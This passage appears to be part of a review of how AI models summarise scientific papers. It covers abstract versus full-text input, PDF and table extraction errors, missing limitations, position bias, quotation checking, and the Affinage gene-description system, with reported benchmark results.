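*A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* (Li, Abbade and colleagues, 2017) collected 17 studies of this kind and found a median inconsistency of 39%. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence. Eleven of the studies compared conference abstracts with papers published later, sometimes years later, and a study can change a lot in that time. The other six compared abstracts with the papers they belong to, which is the relevant comparison for a summariser. Their results vary widely, partly because they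 counted different things. In psychology journals, 13% of abstracts were deficient, compared with 61% in pharmacy journals and 75% in a sample of 40 papers on spinal surgery.

The spinal surgery study also counted abstracts that left out relevant negative results. It is probably the source of another figure in the review, that 40% of abstracts omitted them. If so, the figure is one of the few direct counts of such omissions, but it comes from a very small sample in one specialty.

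A model given only the abstract will repeat the 48% survival figure. If it is given the full paper, it has to detect the conflict between 48% and 58%. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tests whether models detect such contradictions. Its researchers, mostly at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, gave four models the full text of 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found just one of these, and the other two models found none. The models also reported some contradictions that the evaluator had missed, and some that did not exist.

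The researchers then gave the models only the passages, figures or tables that contained each contradiction. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and the small GPT-5 Nano found nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results. The researchers attribute the earlier misses to the limits of the context window, but the papers fitted into it. Models can overlook material in a long text even when it fits, and in the first test they also had to answer dozens of other questions in the same reply. Whatever the cause, a model given the full paper may still miss an error in the abstract.

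### What models leave out

None of the studies described here measures how many of a paper's stated limitations are included in an AI summary. The closest evidence is from the *Trial Files* test, where summaries written after a plain request often lacked the correct sample size, even when it was in the abstract.

Three larger comparisons of people and models address the question less directly. They differ in what the people and models had to read, which matters as much as the scores.

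In the breast cancer study, the specialists and the models both had the full papers. Seven specialists, working in groups of three, answered set questions about each paper's relevance, methods, limitations and evidence. Overall, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the specialists about as well as the specialists agreed with each other. The two Gemini models were more lenient about the evidence. One paper only correlated changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, yet one Gemini model judged that it met eight of ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer, and the other judged that it met all ten.

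The researchers also compared 75 of each model's written answers with the combined answers of the three specialists:

| Model | Omissions | Correct additions | Invented or distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 62 | 7 |

The models' omissions are less alarming than they look, because three specialists together will think of more points than any one of them would. The specialists' answers often covered different points, so a fourth specialist would probably have omitted plenty too. Most of the models' omissions were minor. The more important ones were in answers about methods and limitations, where the models often failed to comment on the sample size, name the country of the study or mention possible errors in the paper. But they gave more detail about procedures and controls, and sometimes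 raised an important point that all three specialists had missed.

The two larger models made no false statements in these answers, so they would have scored perfectly on a check for hallucinations alone, but they still left out a lot. The questions asked directly for limitations, so someone who asks only for a summary will probably get fewer of them.

The second comparison, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), had ten specialists each answer a clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache, in 200 to 300 words with references. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet answered the same questions using abstracts from the PubMed database, while the specialists could read more. The software had each model summarise the relevant abstracts one at a time and then combine the summaries,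 so a detail could be lost at either step.

The specialists then graded one another's answers and the models' without knowing who had written them. For completeness, they started at 10 and took off a point for each missing concept, incomplete statement or missing key reference. The specialists' own answers averaged 8.86, Sonnet's 8.40, GPT-4o's 8.26 and Llama's 7.86. The gap between the specialists and Sonnet could be due to chance, but the specialists' leads over GPT-4o and Llama were statistically significant. On correctness, Sonnet scored 9.12 and the specialists 9.14.

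The graders' comments give a better idea of what was missing. They valued doses, contraindications, landmark trials and details from the body of a paper rather than its abstract. They also liked an author's judgement, such as a warning that it was too early to draw a firm conclusion. Human-written answers weren't always better. One grader found GPT-4o's answer more useful than the specialist's because it gave dose ranges. Another answer, written by a person, recommended inhaling "100%" but left out the word "oxygen".

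The models had only abstracts, so Lozano and colleagues can't tell whether the models left something out or never saw it. The answers date from early 2025 and combine many papers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how current models summarise a single paper.

The third comparison is much larger but is the least informative about limitations. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) assembled BiomedTLDR, a collection of 35,626 short summaries of cited papers that researchers wrote for the reference lists of their own articles. Most are a single sentence of about 25 words. Five open models summarized the same papers from the abstracts alone, with the length of the researcher's summary as a guide, whereas the researchers may have read the full papers.

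One paper in the collection traces a gene region that affects milk production to part of a cattle chromosome. The researcher who summarised it wrote that it shows how to use extensive pedigree records to map such regions in farm animals. That sentence describes the method but omits milk production, the chromosome and the seven bulls in the study. It suits readers who want to know why the paper matters to the field, but not those who want its findings.

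The models stayed closer to the abstracts' wording than the researchers did. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were not in the abstract, compared with 46% for the researchers. Both models and researchers drew mostly on the abstract's results and least on its objectives. Most of the models also wrote summaries well over the requested length, such as DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 60 words.

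Researchers' summaries of the same paper overlapped with each other only slightly more than with the best model's (0.27 against 0.26 on ROUGE-1), which suggests that no single choice of content is correct for a 25-word summary. Lyu and Ke sorted the content into background, objectives, methods, results and conclusions. They had no category for limitations, so we can't tell how often the researchers or the models mentioned limitations, though it can't have been often in 25 words.

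### Length, coverage and faithfulness

A longer summary has room for more of the paper, but also for more mistakes. Suppose the lomavine paper has ten key points, three of them caveats: the aura comparison was exploratory, the trial lasted only twelve weeks, and all the patients came from one clinic. A model writes one claim about each point it includes, and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. Counting only correct claims towards coverage (the share of key points that the summary contains), the averages over many summaries would be:

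| Claims in the summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Summaries with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 81% |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 60% |

The long summary is as faithful as the short one when each claim is scored separately. But under the common rule that one unsupported statement makes a whole summary unfaithful, the failure rate rises from 19% for the short summary to 40% for the long one. A developer could therefore score well under that rule by making summaries shorter. The seven-claim summary could also include every finding, leave out all the caveats, and still have a coverage of 0.67.

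Even a summary with no errors can mislead. Take this one:

"In a twelve-week trial, people taking lomavine had 2.1 fewer migraine days a month than before. Among people with aura, the drug beat the placebo by 1.8 days."

The abstract supports every word of the summary, so the faithfulness score is 1.0. But the summary omits the placebo group's improvement of 1.2 days, so most readers will conclude that the drug prevents about two migraine days a month, when the estimated effect is 0.9. It also omits the warning that the aura comparison was exploratory.

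Coverage would detect these gaps but give them the same weight as any others. Adding the placebo result would raise coverage by as much as adding the number of patients in each group, even though only the placebo result changes what the 2.1 means. Side effects would also get no extra weight, although *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* warns that leaving them out of an abstract could seriously mislead readers about a trial. A better score would give more weight to any point that changes how a reader should understand the main result.

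### Finding limitations that authors did not state

A model can be good at finding and keeping a stated limitation, such as the twelve-week warning, but poor at reporting one that requires background knowledge. For example, reporting that patients could guess which pill they had requires understanding that a dry mouth can reveal who got the drug, and that this matters when patients count their own migraine days.

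In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) used a language model to extract stated limitations from 2,700 papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and criticisms from the papers' published peer reviews. Three graduate students checked 500 samples and agreed that the model had extracted the limitations and not made them up, but they were not asked whether it had missed any.

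The papers mentioned six or seven limitations each on average, and the reviews added another 10 to 12. Reviewers can be wrong, and some of their complaints are probably minor, but authors seem to state well under half of the weaknesses an informed reader would raise.

Al Azher and colleagues then removed the limitations the authors had listed in the papers and asked models to find them, along with the reviewers' criticisms. With a single prompt, GPT-4o mini covered 49% of the combined list when given the rest of the paper and 46% when given only the three sections the researchers considered most relevant, including the abstract. Coverage rose to 65% when several copies of the model took different roles, such as reviewer or methods expert, and one of them also read related papers.

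A model can raise these scores by listing more limitations. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, reached 66% with a similar setup, but only 37% of the limitations it produced matched anything on the combined list. Some of the rest may have been valid points that nobody had raised, while others may have been remarks that fit almost any paper, such as a call for more data.

In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in papers on language technology, for instance by removing an important comparison, so that they did not have to rely on an incomplete list of flaws. They told each model which aspect of the paper to examine and allowed it three answers. GPT-4o found 52% of the planted flaws, while people found 86%. With access to related papers, GPT-4o found 64%, which suggests that it had missed some flaws because it lacked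 information about normal practice in the field. In a small test on biomedical papers, it found 31% without related papers and 50% with them.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. The answers about limitations in the breast cancer study are some evidence of this. Those from GPT-5 and the other models often combined limitations that different specialists had raised, and added some that needed outside knowledge, such as that the usual way of preserving tissue samples can damage genetic material and make a virus harder to detect. But GPT-5 Nano also listed a lack of appropriate controls as a limitation of a paper that had them. An invented limitation could lead a reader to dismiss a sound study.

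If a summary adds a limitation that the authors didn't state, a strict faithfulness check may reject it as unsupported even if it is correct, and readers may think the authors admitted it. The summary should therefore make clear that the limitation isn't the authors' own, for example by saying that they do not discuss whether patients guessed their treatment. Only a model with the full paper can safely say this, because a limitation missing from the abstract may well be in the discussion section.

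## How a model reads a full paper

A service that promises full-text summaries may give the model only the title and abstract if the paper is behind a paywall or the publisher's website blocks automated downloads. The model can still write a fluent summary from those. Unless the service discloses which text it used, readers won't know that the prompt left out the discussion section and the limitations described there.

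### Getting the paper

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much library access affects a literature search. The researchers had two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, search for 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Without a library login, Codex found 42 of the articles and Claude Code found 15. After one of the researchers logged in to their university's subscriptions, Codex found 82 and Claude Code found 79 with the same prompt.

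Paywalls were one of several obstacles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The journal *Weather* offers its articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which software can't search. Web of Science, a subscription database, covers titles, abstracts and keywords but not the body of a paper. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

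This study tested searching, but a summariser needs the same files. Singha Roy and colleagues found that models don't always open a paper even when they can. Neither study measured how often a summary service uses the abstract instead of the full paper without saying so. A service could easily remove this doubt by stating on each summary which text the model received.

### From PDF to text

Once the service has a PDF, software has to extract the text in the right order. Most journals print in two columns, so the software must find the gap between them. One long-standing method, XY-cut, adds up the black pixels along each row and column of the page and splits the page wherever it finds a blank band. If a figure straddles both columns with little space around it, the method can miss the gap. The software may then read straight across the page, joining part of a sentence in the left column to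 part of an unrelated sentence in the right.

GROBID, a widely used program for processing scientific papers, uses machine learning to sort the text into headings, paragraphs, tables and references. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) describes it as weakest on visually complex pages, where figures and tables interrupt the reading order or leak into the surrounding paragraphs. The paper proposes adding a small program that uses the page's visual layout to locate figures, tables and page headers.

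Equations are difficult because their meaning depends on position. A PDF may store the exponent in 10⁻⁵ as ordinary characters that are small and raised. Software that ignores their position will turn a p-value of 10⁻⁵ into "10-5". Charts are worse because they show data as shapes, such as the height of a bar, rather than as text. The model may receive the caption and a few axis labels, but none of the data.

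### A table without its headings

Suppose the lomavine paper has this table of side effects, with 60 people in each group:

| Side effect | Placebo | Lomavine |
|---|---|---|
| Dry mouth | 3 | 14 |
| Nausea | 5 | 6 |

The software misses the row of headings, perhaps because it is white text on a dark band. The model receives this:

"Table 3. Side effects of lomavine compared with placebo. Dry mouth 3 14. Nausea 5 6."

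The caption mentions lomavine first, so the first number in each pair seems to belong to lomavine. The model writes that 3 people on lomavine had a dry mouth, compared with 14 on placebo. It has copied both numbers correctly and read the text sensibly, but the drug's main side effect now looks like a benefit. The abstract doesn't mention side effects, so nothing there contradicts the mistake. A checker that compares the summary with the same damaged text will probably accept it.

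Soric, Manolescu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents*, tested how well 15 tools extract tables. To get a perfect score of 1, a tool has to find every table, report none that don't exist, and reproduce all the rows, columns and cell contents. The results for a selection of the tools were:

| Tool | Biomedical papers | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
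| Mathpix (commercial service) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| MonkeyOCR (document-reading model) | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Docling (open-source library) | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| GROBID | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PyMuPDF (open-source library) | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The general-purpose models did badly on arXiv papers partly because they reported a table on almost every page, when only about one page in seven had one. GPT-4.1 also lost marks for locating tables inaccurately on the page, even when it transcribed them well, so its scores understate how well it read tables. Both models are now old. The low scores for GROBID and PyMuPDF are more worrying, because cheap tools like these appeal to anyone processing papers in bulk.

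A high average accuracy can hide serious errors. If the software swaps two headings in a 40-cell table, 95% of the cells are correct, but every number under those headings is assigned to the wrong group.

### XML, LaTeX and page images

A service can avoid much of this guesswork if it has the source file for the PDF. Many publishers produce XML, in which tags mark each heading, paragraph and table cell. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists often write in LaTeX, a typesetting language that also marks the structure and spells out equations. In the lomavine example, either format would have kept "Placebo" and "Lomavine" attached to their columns.

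Fewer papers are available in structured form, such as LaTeX source, than as PDFs. According to *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025), the research collection S2ORC has 8.1 million papers extracted from PDFs but only 1.5 million with LaTeX source. The source may also belong to an early draft that differs from the published paper, and charts usually remain images. But a structured version seems well worth using where one exists. In the Sci-Surf test, Gemini 2.5 Flash made about half as many critical errors when working from structured web versions of papers as when working from PDFs.

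The other option is to give a model a picture of each page and have it write out the text, tables and equations. The best systems now score nearly 97 out of 100 on the standard test, OmniDocBench v1.6, which has 1,651 pages and averages the scores for text, formulas and tables. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 96.74, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.83, just behind TeleOCR at 96.87. On a harder version of the test, Wild-OmniDocBench, Xiaomi's system scored 87.94.

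Scores were lower on PureDocBench, a newer test. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces the test and uses it to evaluate 58 models. TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages with 87.16, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash with 83.04 and Claude Opus 5 with 82.99. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.15.

Those figures cover ten kinds of document, from invoices to medical records, and academic pages were the easiest. On clean academic pages, TeleOCR scored 94.59 overall and 96.83 for tables, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 92.64 and 93.78. These scores are probably the most relevant to papers, but a language model generated the pages so that no system could have seen them in training. Real journals may have messier layouts.

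A model that reads page images can also make errors that are harder to spot than those of older software, whose output is often visibly garbled when it fails. Because the model generates its transcription, a table can look tidy but contain a wrong number or lack a label. In one PureDocBench example, a model dropped one of three category labels and its 25% weight but kept all three scores. This is much like losing the headings of the lomavine table.

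### Understanding tables and figures

A model also has to understand what it has extracted. *SciClaimEval* (2026) tests this by pairing each claim from a scientific paper with the original table or figure and a slightly altered copy that no longer supports the claim. The strictest score, pair accuracy, counts a claim as correct only if the model judges both versions correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%.

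OpenAI's o4-mini reached a pair accuracy of 65.6% on images of tables, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached 48.0%. On figures, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 38.9%, and even the best model did far worse than people. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be considerably better.

In a comparison cited by *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026), models did substantially better with tables than with figures showing the same data, so differences in the kinds of data that tables and figures usually show could explain only part of the gap. A summary of a result that appears only in a chart therefore deserves more suspicion. When the numbers are also in a table or in the supplementary data, a service would do better to give the model those. *SciTrue* (2026), a later entry in a competition based on the same test, supplied tables as structured data, but its models had to read the figures as images.

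### Chunks and retrieval

Some systems divide the extracted text into chunks, either because a whole paper is too long for their model or to search for the relevant parts. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words. In the lomavine paper, one chunk might end with the 1.8-day difference among people with aura, and the next might begin "This comparison was exploratory". A model given only the first chunk could present the difference as a firm finding. Overlapping neighbouring chunks and cutting at section headings both help.

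Wan and colleagues found some evidence for splitting sources at headings, although it comes from checking summaries rather than writing them. MiniCheck, the small claim-checking model, averaged 63.3% balanced accuracy across eight collections when given natural sections or documents, and 59.6% when given fixed-length chunks.

Retrieval means searching the chunks and passing only the best matches to the model. The search may look for shared words or compare numerical representations of meaning. A language model can also read a short description of each section and choose which ones to fetch. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on medical guidelines. The language model fetched fewer sections than the other methods but included the right one more often.

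Retrieval suits questions better than summaries. A search based on "How many people had a dry mouth?" can look for a particular table, but "Summarise this paper" doesn't specify which passages to find. A search for lomavine's effect on migraine would easily find the main result, but it could miss a sentence warning that patients at a specialist clinic may be unusual. The model would then summarise extracts that might leave out the limitations, even though the service had the full paper. Running separate searches for the methods, harms and limitations would reduce that risk.

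### The whole paper at once

Most current models can take an entire paper, so a service can skip retrieval and put the full text in the prompt. However, researchers have found that models often do best with information near the beginning or end of a long input, an effect known as "lost in the middle". One explanation is that attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, gives extra weight to tokens at both ends regardless of their content. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites evidence of this extra weighting.

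Wan and colleagues tested whether this makes summaries less faithful. They used six collections: papers from arXiv, medical papers from PubMed, groups of research abstracts (MultiXScience), two collections of news stories (MultiNews and DiverseSumm), and SummHay, in which each summary draws on 100 documents. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models wrote the summaries for the first five collections. SummHay came with summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

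Each example from the collections of papers had five sections. MiniCheck compared every summary sentence with each section, and the researchers assigned the sentence to the section that supported it best. A section therefore didn't score badly just because the summary said little about it. In four of the six collections, including both collections of papers, sentences about the middle were generally less faithful than sentences about the beginning or end. Mixtral's sentences were mostly more faithful for the beginning, and Gemini's were more faithful for the middle on SummHay.

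In a paper, however, the middle is also where the methods and results are, and these contain more details to get wrong than an introduction does. Wan and colleagues ran a second test that helps to separate position from content. They rearranged each input so that the parts most similar to a reference summary came first, in the middle or last, and GPT-4o summarised it again. The faithfulness scores were:

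| Collection | Original order | Key parts first | Key parts in the middle | Key parts last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Order mattered a lot for the groups of abstracts and for SummHay, but it made little difference for single papers, whose summaries were slightly more faithful when the key sections were in the middle. The dip in the first test may therefore have more to do with the content of a paper's middle sections than with their position.

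The remedies they tried with GPT-4o had limited success. Telling the model to focus on the beginning or end usually improved faithfulness there, but it often failed to focus on the middle when told to. They also tried summarising each part separately and merging the results, and revising a running summary after each new part. Both methods did worse than the ordinary prompt on all five collections. With the running summary, the model tended either to keep its first version or to concentrate on the last part. Summarising the input in every possible order and combining the summaries didn't help either.

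Recent research suggests that position effects persist but vary considerably. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) says that researchers have seen the "lost in the middle" pattern across model families and input lengths, and reports removing it with extra training on examples where position gives no clue to the answer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which the bias became marginal under realistic retrieval conditions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), models covered the middle videos less well, and allowing longer summaries did not reliably fix this.

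None of these three studies tested summaries of scientific papers, so it's unclear whether the best current models still summarize the middle of a paper less faithfully. Long inputs can also cause problems for other reasons. In the breast cancer study, GPT-5 missed nearly all the contradictions when given the full papers but found most of them when given only the relevant passages.

### Linking sentences to quotations

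A summary is easier to check if the model is prompted to follow each sentence with a supporting quotation from the paper and the name of the section it came from. Ordinary software can then search the paper for those exact words, which catches invented quotations. Deciding whether the quotation supports the sentence is harder, but a reader can do it in seconds without opening the paper.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about four guidelines for heart disease and diabetes. Software checked the quotations, allowing small differences in formatting, and a model judge decided whether they fully supported each claim. The judge agreed well with two human annotators (κ = 0.86 and 0.81). A second step checked whether the sections the tested model had read contained evidence missing from the quotations. The table shows the share of claims that passed each check for five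 of the models.

| Model | Accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Full support after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 seldom made things up, as the last column shows, although its result in the third column looks terrible. Usually the problem was that its sentence included a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the timing. More seriously, in 40 of its 645 claims with quotations, Opus made a recommendation sound stronger than the quoted text did, and in nine it widened the group of patients. Most models improved when the prompt required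 quotations to support every point, though a gap remained.

Research papers may be harder for a model than guidelines, which state their recommendations plainly. Al Kalbani and colleagues had three tools fill in a database about the 102 weather articles, with a quotation and page number for each. All 100 of Codex's quotations were exact and on the right page. Claude Code gave 101 exact quotations, but three had the wrong page number. Google's NotebookLM altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations, and only 42 of the 94 it copied correctly were on the page it gave.

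The tools quoted the articles accurately but often overstated how much they discussed the Spanish plume, so checking only the quotations would not have revealed the errors. Of the 84 articles that mention the plume only in passing, Codex classified 79% as substantial discussions of it, and Claude Code 40%.

Many systems cite a whole paper and leave the reader to find the passage. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked such citations in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the cited papers existed, but one model judge rated 15.9% of them as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. In DeepSeek-V4's answers, the first judge rated only 41.2% of citations as fully supporting the claim and another 45.8% as partially supporting it. The judges were given only titles and abstracts, so they would have marked down claims supported only in the body of the paper.

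Asking a model to cite the exact passage instead of just the document gives readers more to check but is harder for the model. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a Qwen model scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 6 for citing the right passages. A different citation method raised the passage score to 24 but lowered the document score to 49.

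Quotations also reproduce any extraction errors. In the lomavine example, the system could support its false claim about side effects with the quotation "Dry mouth 3 14", and software would find those exact words in the extracted text. A link to the original page would be more useful, because the reader could see the headings.

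## What comparisons of abstract and full-text input have found

The full text of a paper gives a model details and limitations that the abstract leaves out, but it is also much longer, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Comparing the same model's output from both versions of the same papers can show which matters more. Several teams have done this, with conflicting results. Most of them asked for something other than a summary of a single paper, such as an answer to a medical question or a score for research quality.

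### Plain-language summaries by two small models

In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) had two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and MobileLLM-Pro-1B, write plain-language summaries of biomedical papers. Each model has about one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek V3, a large model from 2024.

The test covered 1,305 papers from the PLOS journals and 227 from the journal eLife. Each had a plain-language summary written by the paper's authors at PLOS or by the journal's editors at eLife, whose summaries are about twice as long. Both models worked from the abstract and from the full article. For each input, they were tested with zero, one or three example summaries in the prompt, and after fine-tuning (further training on papers paired with their human summaries).

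Evgin and colleagues scored the summaries on eleven automatic measures. Four compare a summary with the human-written one, four estimate how easy it is to read, and three check its factual consistency with the source. Summaries generated from abstracts had a better average score across all eleven than those generated from full texts, for both models, on both collections and under all four conditions.

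That average is a poor guide to faithfulness because it gives more weight to readability than to factual consistency. With three examples in its prompt, Qwen did better with full articles on five of the eleven measures and with abstracts on the other six, which included the four readability formulas. The averages were 0.74 for abstracts and 0.57 for full articles on both collections. Recalculating them from the published scores without the readability formulas puts full articles ahead, by 0.66 to 0.59 on PLOS and 0.66 to 0.61 on eLife.

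The average also depends on which results are in the comparison. For each measure, Evgin and colleagues set the worst result to 0 and the best to 1, however close together they were. When they compared the four fine-tuned versions on PLOS, this stretched SummaC scores between 0.71 and 0.79 across the whole range from 0 to 1. MobileLLM's summaries from abstracts averaged 0.78 in that comparison, but 0.60 in another that included two more sets of results.

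The three measures of factual consistency are more relevant here. SummaC matches summary sentences to source sentences, FENICE does something similar with individual claims, and LongDocFACTScore is meant for long documents. The table averages each model's scores over the four conditions and two collections.

| Measure | Qwen, abstract | Qwen, full article | MobileLLM, abstract | MobileLLM, full article |
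|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| FENICE | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Qwen scored higher for consistency when given full articles than when given abstracts in all eight SummaC comparisons and seven of the eight FENICE comparisons. MobileLLM scored higher with abstracts in seven of the eight SummaC comparisons and all eight FENICE comparisons. Scores on LongDocFACTScore were higher with abstracts in every comparison.

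Evgin and colleagues write that these measures compare a summary with "the source text". They do not specify whether this was the abstract, the full article, or whichever of the two the model had received, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If it was the model's input, SummaC had many more sentences to match against when that input was a full article, which would favour full text. If it was always the abstract, correct details from the body of a paper would have counted against the full-text summaries.

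Qwen may also have scored well with full articles by copying from them. After fine-tuning on full eLife articles, it reached 0.99 on SummaC, but all four readability formulas rated its summaries the hardest to read of the fine-tuned versions. Sentences copied from a scientific paper would produce both results.

MobileLLM seems to have failed on long inputs. Its ROUGE score was 0.09 after fine-tuning on full PLOS articles, compared with 0.41 after fine-tuning on abstracts, so the full-text version's summaries shared very little wording with the human ones. Evgin and colleagues trained each version only once, and a bad training run could be part of the reason. This result is weak evidence about models that can handle a whole paper.

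No outside experts checked the summaries. The researchers looked at some of the summaries with the lowest factuality scores, and their findings were consistent with the scores. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to larger models.

### Other systems from the BioLaySumm competition

Both collections come from BioLaySumm, a competition for plain-language summaries of biomedical papers that began in 2023. Some teams shortened the papers to the abstract, the abstract and conclusion, or the first ten sentences, while others had a program pick out important sentences. *Overview of the BioLaySumm 2024 Shared Task* (2024) describes one team that compared cutting articles off at a fixed length with splitting them into chunks, and another that trained a medical model on abstracts. The teams also used different models and training methods, so their rankings can't show how much the input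 mattered.

A few teams compared abstracts with full text directly, including Lin and Yu (2025) in *LaySummX at BioLaySumm*. Evgin and colleagues reported that abstracts gave better factuality scores on both PLOS and eLife when the models had no examples or extra training. Results for readability and similarity to the human summaries were mixed.

Lin and Yu's system used the abstract as a search query to find related passages in the body of the paper, then gave both to a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1. They report significantly better relevance and factuality than with the original models or with models tuned individually. This suggests that well-chosen parts of the body can help even when the whole article does not, although some of the improvement over the original models must come from fine-tuning.

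Another 2025 team fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on eLife papers. Evgin and colleagues, who found that abstracts did better overall in their own experiment, report that full text did better on several measures in that team's experiment. The larger model may have made better use of the full articles, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Gene descriptions from Affinage

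Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, compared abstract and full-text input using much stronger models. Affinage is a system that uses published research to describe what 19,293 human protein-coding genes do. Each description draws on many papers, so it is closer to a short literature review than to a summary of one paper.

The system works in three steps, and only the last two use a language model. First, ordinary software searches the PubMed database for papers with the gene's name in the title. It removes papers that only mention the gene in a long list, as well as papers about a different gene with the same abbreviation.

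Claude Sonnet 4.6 then extracts findings from the abstracts. Its instructions are to keep only findings supported by a direct experiment, and to leave out correlations, untested computer predictions and ideas that a paper raises and then rejects. Each finding is stored with the experimental method, date and source paper.

In the last step, Claude Opus 4.8 writes the description from the list of findings, without seeing the abstracts. It cites each finding by its number in the list, and software replaces that number with the right reference, so the model has little opportunity to invent a reference.

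Di Bernardo and Cheeseman developed the system on 100 genes, about half of which they chose because they were difficult. When they skipped the extraction step and gave the abstracts directly to the writing model, it produced no substantive descriptions, compared with 77 to 80 when they kept the step. This may be partly because the writing prompt was designed for a list of findings.

For 20 of the 100 genes, the papers did not establish what the gene does, so the right response was to write nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description for 19 of them, while Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 each wrote one. Because models can improve this much from one version to the next, findings about older models may no longer hold.

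Two further tests checked whether the model was writing from the papers or from memory. In the first, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman gave it the name of a gene and no papers, and it declined to write in all 18 trials. In the second, they gave it the name of one gene with abstracts about another. A model relying on memory would have described the named gene and cited papers it had not been given. The model never did this in 18 trials. It refused eight times and wrote from the supplied abstracts ten times. Those ten descriptions were faithful to the abstracts, but a user who looked up the named gene would have read about the wrong one.

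To measure errors, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman split the descriptions of the test genes into 388 claims. Prometheus, a model judge from a different model family, compared each claim with the abstracts, and the researchers reviewed every claim it flagged. They confirmed one error (0.26%) and found no contradictions. Most of the flags were false alarms. For example, the judge tended to check a claim against only the first of several cited abstracts. The errors usually came from confusing similar genes, such as attributing the functions of SLC16A3 to SLC16A4.

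The true error rate could be higher, because the researchers did not review claims that the judge had passed. Across all the genes, the judge flagged 2.05% of 97,111 claims, including 28 that it labeled contradicted, and nobody reviewed those flags. The check also used only the abstracts, so it could not catch errors in them. It was not designed to catch overstatement either. The writing prompt calls for unhedged prose, with open questions listed separately, so a description could present a tentative finding as firm and still count as supported.

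### Affinage with full papers

Di Bernardo and Cheeseman then repeated the extraction step for the 100 test genes using full papers. They could obtain only about 46% of the cited papers, mostly because of paywalls. For the 76 genes with a substantive description from both the abstract and full-text inputs, the number of extracted findings rose 16.2%, from 925 to 1,075. Extraction used about 15 times as many tokens.

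The extra findings did not improve the descriptions, at least by Prometheus's ratings, which favored the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, with 33 ties. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for a project of this size. They think fetching only the results sections with new information would be more promising than reading whole papers.

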